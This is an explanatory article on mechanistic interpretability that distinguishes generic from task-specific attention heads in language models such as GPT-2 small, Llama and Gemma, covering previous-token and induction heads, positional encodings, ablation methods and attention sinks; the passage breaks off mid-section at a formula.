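# Generic and task-specific attention heads in language models

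## Attention heads, circuits and what "generic" means

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Most language models are transformers, in which only the attention heads carry information from one token to another. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used for much of the detailed research, has 144 heads, and Meta's newer Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024. Some heads matter for almost any text, and others for a narrow kind of task such as arithmetic. Telling them apart is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computation a trained network performs. This is hard partly because people use the word "generic" for several different properties of a head.

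### How a transformer predicts a token

The model first turns each token into a vector, which is the starting value of that token's residual stream. The residual stream is a running vector that every later component reads from and adds to. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one MLP block. A head reads from the residual streams at the current and earlier tokens and adds a vector to the current one. An MLP block transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling them to sum to one.

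Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at token $i$ as a weighted sum over the tokens up to that point:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream vector at token $j$ as it reaches the head, and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix learned for that head and fixed after training. The attention weight $a_{ij}$ is the share of attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$. These weights are positive and sum to one. To calculate them, the head computes a query from token $i$ and a key from each token $j$, and a better match gives a larger weight. Specifically, $a_{ij}$ is the softmax over $j$ of $x_i W_{QK} x_j^{\top}/\sqrt{d_h}$, where $W_{QK}$ is a second fixed matrix and $d_h$ is the size of the head's internal vectors. The query and keys therefore determine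 which tokens the head reads from, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it passes on. For example, a head with a weight of 0.6 on "Mary" adds 0.6 times the vector that $W_{OV}$ produces for "Mary", plus smaller multiples of the vectors it produces for the other tokens.

Components only add to the stream, so the final logits are also a sum (setting aside a normalisation step at the end), with one term for each head, one for each MLP block and one for the token's own embedding. It therefore makes sense to ask how much a single head contributes. The sum counts only direct contributions, but an early head can add almost nothing to the logits and still matter a great deal because it changes the input to a later head.

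### Two tasks and the tools for studying them

A lot of the evidence about heads in GPT-2 small comes from two small tasks. For indirect object identification, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave the model unfinished sentences that mention two people. For example, it should predict "Mary" after reading "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The greater-than task, from Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", where any two-digit continuation from 46 upwards makes sense.

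The usual score for the names task is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The greater-than task has many right answers, so Hanna and colleagues subtracted the total probability on invalid years from the total on valid ones. GPT-2 small scored 81.7% on this probability difference.

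To test whether a component matters for such a score, researchers ablate it, meaning they remove its output and measure how the score changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of prompts, which keeps whatever those prompts have in common and discards what varies. Resampled ablation replaces it with the component's output on one other prompt. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, possibly because later components rely on the average output as a constant. They used mean ablation, averaging over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". Averaging over the original prompts would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which largely determines the answer.

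Activation patching makes the same swap as resampled ablation, but uses a contrast prompt chosen so that the behaviour under study is absent or different. The experimenter replaces a component's output on the original prompt with its output on the contrast prompt. For greater-than, the contrast prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". If patching in a component's output from the 1701 run makes the model predict an end year such as 1720 for a war that began in 1745, that component was carrying the start year or something computed from it. Both groups relied mainly on path patching, a finer version that changes the output only along chosen routes to later components.

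Such experiments yield a circuit, a small set of components and their connections that is said to produce the behaviour. The standard check is to ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the score remains.

### One prompt through the indirect-object circuit

A person could solve the names task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and answering with the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads in GPT-2 small that together do roughly this. Heads are usually labelled by layer and then head number, both counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

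The first step happens at "went", the token after the first "John". Two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, read from "John" and add information about that name to the residual stream at "went", so the vector there now encodes which word came before it.

Two kinds of head detect the repetition at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads (0.1 and 3.0, plus a less clear-cut one, 0.10) attend to the first "John" and add information about its position. Induction heads (5.5 and 6.9, plus the less clear-cut 5.8 and 5.9) attend to "went", which they find using information that the previous-token heads wrote there. An induction head normally finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, which here would mean predicting "went" again. In this circuit, the induction heads' output instead marks "John" as a repeat and indicates where it occurred earlier. Wang and colleagues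 did not work out how this happens.

Everything else takes place at the final "to". Four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; the S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and move what they find there to the last position. What they add alters the queries of later heads so that those heads attend less to "John". It contains two signals, one for the name itself and one for the position of its first occurrence. To separate them, the experimenters patched in outputs from prompts where one signal or the other was wrong. The resulting logit difference came out close to

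$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each $S$ is 1 for a correct signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. Position counts for more than twice as much as identity.

The last heads in the circuit are the name mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. At the token "to", they attend to the names, and the S-inhibition heads cause most of that attention to land on "Mary" (0.59 on average). The name mover heads then copy the name they attend to by raising its logit. To check this, Wang and colleagues passed names directly through each head's $W_{OV}$ and found the same name among the top five output logits more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head.

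The remaining ten heads are two negative name movers and eight backup name movers. The negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to. The reason is not known, but one guess is that this hedges against confident mistakes. The backup name movers contribute little until the regular ones are removed. When the experimenters knocked out all three regular name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

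The 26 heads kept 87% of the original logit difference when every other head was mean-ablated. That is a good score, but the test did not ablate the MLP blocks. In a separate experiment, ablating the first MLP block reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the list of 26 heads omits at least one component that the model needs to answer correctly.

The greater-than circuit divides the work differently. A few heads in layers 5 to 9 attend from the last token to "45" and add a vector representing that year. MLP blocks 8 to 11 compare the years, and blocks 9 and 10 raise the logits of later years fairly directly. When only this circuit received the real prompt and the rest of the model received the 1701 prompt, the model kept 89.5% of its probability difference.

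### Three meanings of "generic"

Heads 2.2 and 4.11 look like obvious candidates for generic heads, since nothing about reading the previous token has to do with names or gifts. But "generic" could mean any of the following:

- The head is active on almost every input. Whatever the text, it attends in its usual pattern and adds its usual sort of vector.
- Almost every task needs the head. Remove it, and performance falls on tests that have nothing to do with each other.
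- The head has a description that names no task. "Reads from the token just before" is such a description, and "copies the recipient's name" is not.

A head that is generic in one of these senses may not be generic in another. Wang and colleagues found that, on sequences of random tokens, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model. They are therefore active well beyond the names task, and their description mentions no task. But this doesn't establish that most tasks need them, and neither head appears in the greater-than circuit. That task may not need them, or comparing a prompt containing 1745 with one containing 1701 may be unable to detect a head whose output is much the same on both.

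Induction heads can be described without reference to any task, but in a text without repetition they have no earlier occurrence to find. A head can also behave less regularly than its task-free label suggests. Earlier work on indirect objects had labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, another small model, a previous-token head. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) rechecked it on 150 ordinary texts in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and found that it gave its highest attention to the previous token only 42% of the time.

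Some heads are needed for many tasks, although nobody yet knows what they compute. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found several of these "universal heads" in Llama and Qwen models. One is L1H29 (layer 1, head 29) in Llama 3.1 8B. Without it, the model answered every programming problem in one test set with the same function for checking whether a number is prime. It is hard to infer from this failure what the head normally does. Another universal head in the same model, L0H31, attends overwhelmingly to the first token of the text, which suggests a link to attention sinks, positions that receive much attention regardless of the text's content.

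A head can also be active on a task without being necessary for it. On the indirect-object prompts, the name mover heads write the answer, but removing them barely reduces the model's performance because backup heads take over. A circuit can even be fully active and produce the wrong answer. Given "The war ended in the year 1745 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small still predicts years after 1745, and Hanna and colleagues traced the error to the greater-than circuit.

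Researchers tend to name heads after the prompts they happened to study, which adds to the confusion. Head 9.9 is called a "name mover" in the indirect-object circuit and a "letter mover" in a circuit for completing acronyms ("The Chief Executive Officer" to "CEO"), which Haklay and colleagues include in their review of earlier work. The description "copies the token it attends to" would cover both. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that most of their name movers also push towards the right next token on repeated random text, where there is no indirect object to identify.

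The most important sense of "generic" for judging circuits is based on need. In this sense, a generic component is a head or MLP block that matters for many unrelated predictions. Bair and colleagues likewise define a task-specific head as one whose removal does substantial damage to one task and little to unrelated ones. Neither definition specifies how many tasks to test or how much damage is "little", and a head can easily fit neither.

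The distinction matters partly because it affects whether a circuit explains anything about its task. Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that a component may be critical for one task only because it is critical for every task, in which case finding it reveals little about how the model performs that one. When they intersected the circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, including addition, indirect objects and school science questions, they found 17 components common to all six. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were heads, one of them an attention sink.

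It also determines whether someone can edit or remove part of a model and leave its other abilities intact. Bair and colleagues zeroed five heads of Llama 3.1 8B that their method had picked out for mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, fell by 40.6 percentage points, while the average over four general tests fell by about 1 point. Zeroing L1H29 alone lowered the maths score (averaged over GSM8K and a set of plain arithmetic questions) by 81.3 points, but it also lowered the programming score by 63.4 points and the general score by 37.9. L1H29 would look like the most important maths head if it were judged by the maths scores alone.

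## How a previous-token head works

An attention head chooses which tokens to read from by comparing a query with keys. The vectors for two words contain nothing about which word came first, so the model has to supply position information for a head to find the previous token. GPT-2 small adds a position vector to each token's vector at the start, while many newer models build position into the comparison between queries and keys. Previous-token heads work quite differently under these two methods.

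### How GPT-2 small represents position

GPT-2 small has 1,024 learned position vectors, one for each position in its input. The post *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* reports that these vectors form a helix but does not settle why. A previous-token head could in principle use them to find the previous token, by computing the preceding position's vector from the current one and attending to the position that matches.

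To test this, an experimenter can replace the position vectors with averages over groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions share the same vector. This hardly changes GPT-2 small's output. Given a prompt that leads it to repeat an earlier word such as "apple", the model still assigns more than 99% of the probability to that word or a variant of it. Its main previous-token heads, 2.2, 3.3 and 4.11, keep nearly the same attention patterns. Performance starts to break down only with groups of around 50 or 100. In a quick check of all 144 heads, the averaging clearly affected two, 0.4 and 0.7. Both are in layer 0, where heads have no other source of position information.

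Later heads have another source of information about order, because each token can read only from itself and earlier tokens. An early head that spreads its attention evenly averages over 40 tokens at position 40 and over 41 at position 41. These averages differ slightly, so the head's output drifts gradually along the text. The drift carries this information even when ten positions share an address.

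To see the position signal in later layers, one can feed the model a single token repeated 1,024 times and subtract the average over all positions from the residual stream at a given layer. The remainder depends almost entirely on position, whichever token is repeated. It also forms a helix, in nearly the same directions as the original but with a different shape. A head in layer 2 or 3 reads this processed signal rather than the original vectors.

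*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) provides independent evidence for a processed position signal. Tokens in the second half of the texts gave the first position an average of 0.563 of their attention. Swapping the raw position vectors of the first two positions barely changed this average (0.557), but swapping the versions transformed by the first MLP block reduced it to 0.035. The experiment concerned attention sinks, so it doesn't prove that previous-token heads read the same signal. It does suggest that evenly spread attention does only part of the processing and that an MLP block also does some.

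### Ruling out the current token

The number of heads that count as previous-token heads depends on the definition. In 69 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the previous token gets more attention, averaged over many texts, than the current token or the token at any other distance. These heads differ widely in how strongly they attend to it. Head 3.3 gives the previous token about twice as much attention as all other tokens combined, and head 4.11 gives it about a hundred times as much. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) used a stricter rule for other models, requiring the previous token to get at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were uniform. In a text of 256 tokens, that is about 39% of the head's attention.

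Head 2.2 shows how the rougher heads work. Near the current token, the head's raw attention scores rise with position, and masking removes every token after the current one. Together, these would leave the current token with the highest score. However, the head also lowers the score of any token whose vector resembles the current token's. The current token resembles itself most of all, so its score drops below the previous token's.

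Suppose, for illustration, that the scores rise by 1 per position, with 4 for the current token, 3 for the previous one, 2 for the one before that, and so on. The softmax would give the current token 63% of the attention and the previous token 23%. If the self-matching penalty lowers the current token's score by 4, to 0, the previous token gets 61% and the current token 3%.

A query that points along the helix separates neighbouring positions more reliably than one that points directly at the previous token's position on the helix. With a direct query, the positions on either side would score almost as highly. Other information in the residual stream also leaks into the directions that encode position, and could easily make one of those neighbours score highest.

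This mechanism should work less well when the same token occurs twice in a row, because the previous token then resembles the current one too, and the penalty lowers both scores. GPT-2 small's previous-token heads do have trouble with such repeats, including head 4.11, which otherwise almost always attends to the previous token.

### How head 4.11 gets a sharper pattern

The raw scores of head 4.11 peak at the previous token, whereas those of six earlier heads (1.0, 2.2, 2.4, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.7) dip at the current token. A head can easily favour tokens that resemble the current one, because the query and the keys then encode the same thing. But to favour the previous token, it needs information in the current token's vector that already identifies the previous one. The six earlier heads could have added this information, in which case 4.11 combines their rough signals into a precise one.

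Head 4.11 depends on what earlier heads write. One test blocked every fifth token from attending to the token before it in layers 0 to 3. 4.11's pattern broke down, even though the original position vectors stayed intact. The test doesn't identify which earlier heads matter, because the block affects both the evenly spread heads and the rough previous-token heads.

A second test separates them better. Averaging the processed position signal in groups of ten just before head 2.2 badly damages that head's pattern. Doing the same just before 4.11 does little harm, as expected if the rough heads have already found the previous token. Neither test shows exactly how 4.11 combines the signals.

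Other work on GPT-2 small fits this picture. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits each head's output into separate features, and all the features examined for 4.11 pointed to a previous-token head. The post *positional kernels of attention heads* approaches the question from the attention scores. It treats each key as the sum of a positional part $P_j$ and a content part $E_j$. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, the attention weight becomes a product:

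$$a_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot P_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot E_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $q_i$ is the query at token $i$. The first factor, rescaled to sum to one, is the pattern the head would have if content made no difference. Many of these patterns are broad in layer 1, and many are sharply local in layers 2 and 3. Those of the induction heads in layer 5 are close to uniform, so these heads can find a match anywhere in the text. The split into position and content is only approximate after layer 0, but the sharply local patterns appear in earlier layers than the induction heads, as the mechanism requires.

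### The rotary route

Many newer models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, use rotary position encoding instead of adding position vectors. The model divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Since the query and key both rotate, their match depends on the distance between their tokens. Each pair rotates at its own speed, from 1 radian per token down to roughly 1/10,000 of a radian in the standard version.

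Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, showed how one head can use this to find the previous token. Give every token the same query arrow $\psi$, and give every token a key that is the same arrow turned ahead by one step. A key one position back has rotated one step less than the query, so the head start exactly cancels the difference and the arrows line up. For a token $d$ positions back, and a rotation speed of $\theta$ radians per token, the score is

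$$\|\psi\|^2\cos\big(\theta(d-1)\big)$$

The cosine is largest at $d=1$, but how clearly the previous token stands out depends on the speed:

| Distance back, $d$ | Cosine for $\theta=1$ | Cosine for $\theta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (current token) | 0.54 | 0.99995 |
| 1 (previous token) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.99995 |
| 3 | −0.42 | 0.9998 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.998 |

If $\|\psi\|^2$ is 10, the fast rotation gives the previous token about 99 times as much attention as either token next to it. The slow rotation gives it only 0.05% more than either one.

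As the last row shows, fast rotation can produce false matches. A rotation of 1 radian per token comes almost full circle after six tokens, so the token seven back scores nearly as well as the previous one, and at distance 45 the cosine is 0.9998. A long enough arrow could still separate them in theory, but in practice combining several speeds does so with shorter arrows. Gemma 7B's second-fastest pair turns by about 0.93 radians per token, and its cosine at distance 45 is −0.99, which cancels the false match.

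A single head with no position encoding cannot act as a previous-token head. Barbero and colleagues' proof uses a start token followed by the same word twice. Without position encoding, the two copies have identical keys, so the head must give them equal attention, and neither can receive more than half. The proof covers only a head in isolation, and a stack of layers can still recover order from masking.

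Gemma 7B has a previous-token head in its first layer, whereas GPT-2 small has no comparably sharp one before layer 4. For seven tokens in a sample text, the Gemma head's scores ranged from 13.7 to 35.3 for the previous token and from −1.5 to 5.2 for the current token. The smallest gap for a single token was 10.6, which makes the attention weight on the previous token about 40,000 times that on the current one. Barbero and colleagues describe the learned solution as strikingly similar to their construction. That is a bit generous for this head, since its scores reached only 18–45% of the maximum possible for queries and keys of those lengths. The head does use the fastest rotations, though, whereas Gemma mostly uses slow ones elsewhere.

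### Positional and symbolic heads

In the rotary construction, attention scores don't depend on what the tokens are, because every token has the same query and the same key before rotation. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, used this property to define positional behavior. A head behaves positionally on a text if rearranging the earlier tokens leaves the score at each position unchanged, and symbolically if each score moves with its token. An ideal previous-token head is positional, while a head that attends to the name "Mary" wherever it occurs is symbolic.

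A head can be both positional and symbolic only if it gives all the earlier tokens the same score. When two tokens are swapped, positional behaviour keeps the score at each position unchanged, while symbolic behaviour moves the scores with the tokens, so a head can do both only if the two scores were already equal. Urrutia and colleagues also proved that if a head is nearly positional and nearly symbolic, its scores are nearly equal.

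Real heads fall in between, so the researchers scored how positional and how symbolic each one was. They gave Gemma 2 2B a list of 256 people and their favourite colours, swapped pairs of entries, and measured how much the attention stayed in place and how much it followed the entries. Early layers were mostly positional and later ones more symbolic. The researchers also examined each rotation speed separately and found that slow rotations behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally. The fastest often scored high on both measures, which indicates almost uniform attention.

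This last result seems to conflict with Gemma 7B's previous-token head, which relies on the fastest rotations. The scoring method may explain part of the difference. Urrutia and colleagues averaged attention over whole entries, such as "Alice likes the color Red". The fastest rotation repeats about every six tokens, so averaging over an entry of similar length would hide most of its effect. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) later revised the scores to give more weight to swaps that involve heavily attended tokens. This should suit previous-token heads better, since most swaps don't involve the one token they attend to.

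Some heads combine position and content. Gemma 7B has a head that attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, as in "I'm", and otherwise to the start of the text. Its raw attention scores are about 7 for an apostrophe one token back, 2 for the start token, and 0 or less for everything else. Barbero and colleagues found that fast rotations detect the apostrophe's position, while a slow one provides the default attention to the start. Such a head is useful only for particular text, so attending to the previous token does not by itself make a head generic.

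### Different traces in the weights

If models build previous-token heads in different ways, a test that recognises them by their weights in one model may fail in another. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) checked this in seven models. For each head, Li measured how much of $W_{QK}$, the matrix that compares queries with keys, acts as a rotation. This measure is the total size of the imaginary parts of the matrix's eigenvalues, divided by the total size of the eigenvalues.

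Li then took each model's five strongest previous-token heads and ranked them against all the heads in the same model. In the three rotary models, their median fell between the 79th and 89th percentiles, so they were unusually rotational. In GPT-2 small and two other models with learned position vectors, it fell between the 14th and 23rd. In a model using ALiBi, which lowers attention scores directly according to distance, it was at the 26th. Seven models is a small sample, though, and only one used ALiBi.

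In the rotary models, Li also removed, one head at a time, the part of the rotation that makes a head's score depend on direction. This flattens the peak at the previous token. The largest effect on repeated sequences always came from one of the two strongest previous-token heads. In Llama 3 8B, for example, removing this part from L14H26 raised the loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct next token) from 0.30 to 0.91. Removing it from most other strong previous-token heads individually made almost no difference, possibly because these heads back each other up.

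Models develop these mechanisms by default, but other solutions are possible. Li trained small two-layer models while penalising the direction-dependent part of the rotation. The models still developed previous-token heads and learned to continue repeated patterns, but took about 1.4 times as long.

### How an induction head uses the output

Continuing a repeated pattern is the best-understood use of a previous-token head's output. Suppose a text contains "ninja turtle" and later "ninja" again. Predicting "turtle" by induction takes two steps:

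1. At "turtle", a previous-token head adds information about "ninja", just as heads 2.2 and 4.11 add information about "John" at "went" in the indirect-object circuit.
2. At the second "ninja", an induction head forms a query for a token whose predecessor was "ninja". The key at "turtle" matches. The head reads the word there and raises its logit.

The steps have to happen in different layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that "turtle" and the second "ninja" initially share no information, so the induction head would have nothing to match if both steps happened in the same layer. The minimal model trained in that paper for this kind of task has two layers, with one head in each and no MLP blocks.

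Head 4.11 seems to do the first step in GPT-2 small. Li measured how closely the output of each earlier head aligns with what an induction head compares. For induction heads 5.1, 5.5 and 6.9, head 4.11 ranked first among all heads in earlier layers (60, 60 and 72 respectively). Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are also the main induction heads in the indirect-object circuit.

Changing where head 4.11 attends can change the word that GPT-2 small predicts. In a prompt that leads the model to repeat a phrase, the model normally gives "turtle" a 99% probability after "ninja". An experimenter redirected 4.11's attention so that the head marked "pirate", elsewhere in the prompt, as the word following "ninja", and also doubled the head's output. The model then gave "pirate" a 65% probability and "turtle" 26%. This is good evidence that later heads use 4.11's output to select which word to copy.

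Redirecting the attention made little difference to the probabilities without the doubling. Later heads may also use the rougher signals from 2.2, 3.3 and the others, which still marked "turtle" as the word after "ninja". If so, 4.11 is the clearest but not the only source of previous-token information, and removing it alone would understate how much the model relies on that information.

Previous-token heads and induction heads also develop at about the same time. In two Pythia models, Li found that the main previous-token head's attention to the previous token rose from 0.37 to 0.95 between steps 512 and 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Induction followed within the same short period. In three larger models, Xu found that both kinds of head had formed within the first 2.1% of training.

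### What the simple account leaves out

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism behind induction becomes more complex in larger models. The two-step account is incomplete even for a very small model. The evidence comes from causal scrubbing, a strict form of resampled ablation. The experimenter specifies which information a behaviour is supposed to depend on and replaces everything else with values from an unrelated text. If the account is right, the model should perform as well as before.

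The model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks. The test used ordinary web text but counted only predictions that followed tokens for which induction tends to help. The loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the outputs of the two induction heads came from another text. The test measured how much of this 0.053 difference an explanation could recover.

According to the simple account, an induction head's keys depend only on the previous-token head, while its queries and the information it copies depend only on the token embeddings. Restricting all three to these sources recovered 35% of the difference. Restricting only the copied information recovered 90%, only the keys 79%, and only the queries 51%. So the previous-token head supplied most of the information needed for the keys, and the account was least accurate about the queries.

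Broader accounts did better:

| What the account allows | Loss difference recovered |
|---|---|
| The simple two-step account | 35% |
| Also the other layer-0 heads, with attention weights from an unrelated text | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for both queries and keys | 76% |
| Also three layer-0 heads that read copies of the current token | 86% |
| Also regular exceptions in the previous-token head's attention | 89% |

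The third row makes sense if induction heads match more than one token. The model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "Durs" appears again, a match on both "D" and "urs" is better evidence for "ley" than a match on "urs" alone.

The exceptions in the last row show that this model's previous-token head doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", it skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". After "a", it often attends two tokens back, and at a full stop it attends unusually strongly to the full stop itself. Allowing for a few such cases raised the recovery for the keys from 91% to 94%. The head's attention thus depends partly on the tokens themselves, and the induction heads use this.

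## Measuring which heads matter for any prediction

A head may attend to the previous token on every text and still add very little to the residual stream, so its attention pattern doesn't show how much it matters. Activation patching measures this better, but only for the task that the prompts represent, and it requires suitable contrast prompts. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, wanted a measure that works on any text. They ran the model once without changing anything and calculated how much each component contributed.

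### Tracing a prediction backwards

The calculation relies on each vector in the residual stream being a sum. After a layer's attention heads, the vector at a token equals the old vector plus one term, $a_{ij}\,x_jW_{OV}$, for each pair of a head and a token it can read from. At the tenth token in GPT-2 small, that makes 120 terms plus the old vector. After the MLP block, the vector is the sum of only two terms, the vector before the block and the block's output.

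For any such sum $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, Ferrando and Voita measure how close each term comes to the total:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1,\; 0\big)$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The proximity is positive if the term is nearer to the total than a vector of zeros would be. Dividing by the sum of all the proximities turns it into a share:

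$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

Suppose $y=(4,2)$ is the sum of $z_1=(3,1)$ and $z_2=(1,1)$. The size of $y$ is 6. The distance from $z_1$ to $y$ is 2, which gives a proximity of 4. The distance from $z_2$ to $y$ is 4, which gives a proximity of 2. The importances are therefore 2/3 and 1/3.

A term that points against the total gets zero importance. If the same $y$ were the sum of $(5,2)$ and $(-1,0)$, the importances would be 1 and 0, even though removing $(-1,0)$ would change the total.

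To find the route behind a prediction, the algorithm works from the top of the model down:

1. Start with the vector at the last token after the last layer.
2. Calculate the importance of every term in the sum that produced it.
3. Keep the terms whose importance exceeds a threshold and drop the rest.
4. Go to the vectors that the remaining terms came from, and repeat until nothing is left to trace.

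For the indirect-object prompts, Ferrando and Voita used a threshold of 0.03, which kept only terms that supplied more than 3% of a vector. They count a head as active on a prompt if at least one of its terms is in the route. The routes in GPT-2 small consisted largely of heads from the circuit that Wang and colleagues had already published. They also included several heads outside that circuit that were active on nearly every prompt. Most of this extra activity disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for a contrast prompt.

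The method is also fast because it needs only one run of the model per prompt. It took 5 seconds for a batch of 50 indirect-object prompts, whereas ACDC, an algorithm that automates patching, takes about 8 minutes.

The method is fast partly because it treats the attention weights as fixed numbers. It therefore measures what a head passed on given where it attended, but not what made it attend there. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads matter because they change where the name mover heads attend, and the method can detect them only if the vectors they add are large. A head that adds a small vector could decide the answer by redirecting a later head and still fall below the threshold.

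### Generic heads in Llama 2 7B

Ferrando and Voita then applied the measure to Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta, on 1,000 sentences of ordinary web text. They recorded the importance of every head and MLP block for the residual stream at each token, rather than tracing individual predictions, and counted how often each head's importance exceeded a threshold of 0.01. A contribution therefore counted even if no later component used it.

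A head counted as a previous-token head if more than half of its influence, measured by its contributions rather than its attention weights, came from the previous token in at least 70% of cases. Llama 2 7B has several such heads, and almost all were by far the most important in their layers. This is the most direct evidence that previous-token heads are generic in a large model, since the sentences had no common task.

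The result extends a 2019 finding by Voita and colleagues that previous-token heads were the most important heads in the encoders of translation models, the parts that read the source sentence. An encoder can read in both directions and doesn't predict the next token, so it was not obvious that the finding would carry over to language models.

Llama 2 7B also has subword merging heads, which had likewise turned up in translation models in 2019. These heads put together words that the model has split into several tokens. Take "Dursley", split into "D", "urs" and "ley". At "ley", a subword merging head reads mainly from "D" and "urs", and at "urs" it reads from "D". At "D" it adds almost nothing. The formal definition has two parts:

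- In at least 70% of cases, later pieces of a word draw more than half of the head's influence from earlier pieces of the same word.
- In at least 70% of cases, the head's total influence on the first piece of a word is no more than 0.005%.

The second condition separates these heads from previous-token heads. At "urs", both kinds would read from "D", because the earlier piece is also the previous token. At "D", a previous-token head would read from the word before, while a subword merging head would not.

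The subword merging heads in Llama 2 7B are in the lower layers, where they are among the most important heads. They complicate the idea of a generic head, because they help with text on any subject but only with some tokens. Circuit studies can easily miss them, since researchers often write prompts that avoid words that the tokenizer splits. For example, Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, studied four tasks in three models and built every prompt from words that are single tokens in all three.

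The type of token affects other components as well. Ferrando and Voita recorded the importance of every component at each token as a vector, and plotted these vectors so that similar ones lay close together. Function words such as "the" and "of" grouped by part of speech. Nouns, verbs and other content words mostly mixed together, but the first pieces of words were clearly separate from later pieces, and the first digits of numbers from later digits. The current token's part of speech also explained the pattern better than the next token's. So the components the model uses depend a good deal on the token it is reading, as well as on the one it is about to predict.

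Heads and MLP blocks were most active in the lower layers. In higher layers, individual heads passed the threshold less often, which fits the idea that lower layers do general processing and higher ones do more specialised work. The MLP block in the last layer was an exception and contributed a great deal.

### Heads that matter for one domain

A head that matters a lot for a rare kind of text can still have a low average score on web text. Ferrando and Voita therefore repeated the measurement on code, on English, Russian, Italian and Spanish sentences, and on addition and subtraction problems. The most important heads for addition were among the lowest-scoring heads on web text. Code and non-English text each had their own important heads, distinct from the addition heads.

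Addition and subtraction shared most of their important heads, but a few heads were active on only one of the two. These heads are more specialized than ones that only distinguish mathematics from prose, and Ferrando and Voita suggest that they may take part in the reasoning itself. Some heads were active on non-English text in general, but none were specific to Russian, Italian or Spanish. They think this is probably because the training data contained too little of each language.

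Each head's $W_{OV}$ is the fixed matrix that determines what the head passes on. Breaking this matrix down into its main output directions, and looking up which tokens each direction makes more likely, shows what the specialised heads write. Two heads that were active on code gave sensible results. One direction of L19H17 promotes forms of "return" and another promotes forms of "function", while L17H25 has directions for Apple software and for Java. L23H6, which was active on non-English text, promotes word pieces from several languages.

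This check is useful support because neither the matrix nor the result depends on which text the model reads. The labels are still rough. For example, L13H17 also counts as a non-English head, but one of its main directions promotes "Sydney", "Queensland" and "Australian".

None of these measurements involved removing a head. Bair and colleagues provided stronger evidence that a model needs its specialised heads by zeroing five maths heads in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B.

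### Attention sinks

Ferrando and Voita used contributions to measure which heads matter because attention weights are a poor measure of importance. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it has to attend to some token even when none is relevant. Often it attends to the first token, which is usually the attention sink because every later token can attend to it.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) measures this with a simple score, the average attention that the first token receives from all the tokens in a text:

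$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{t,1}$$

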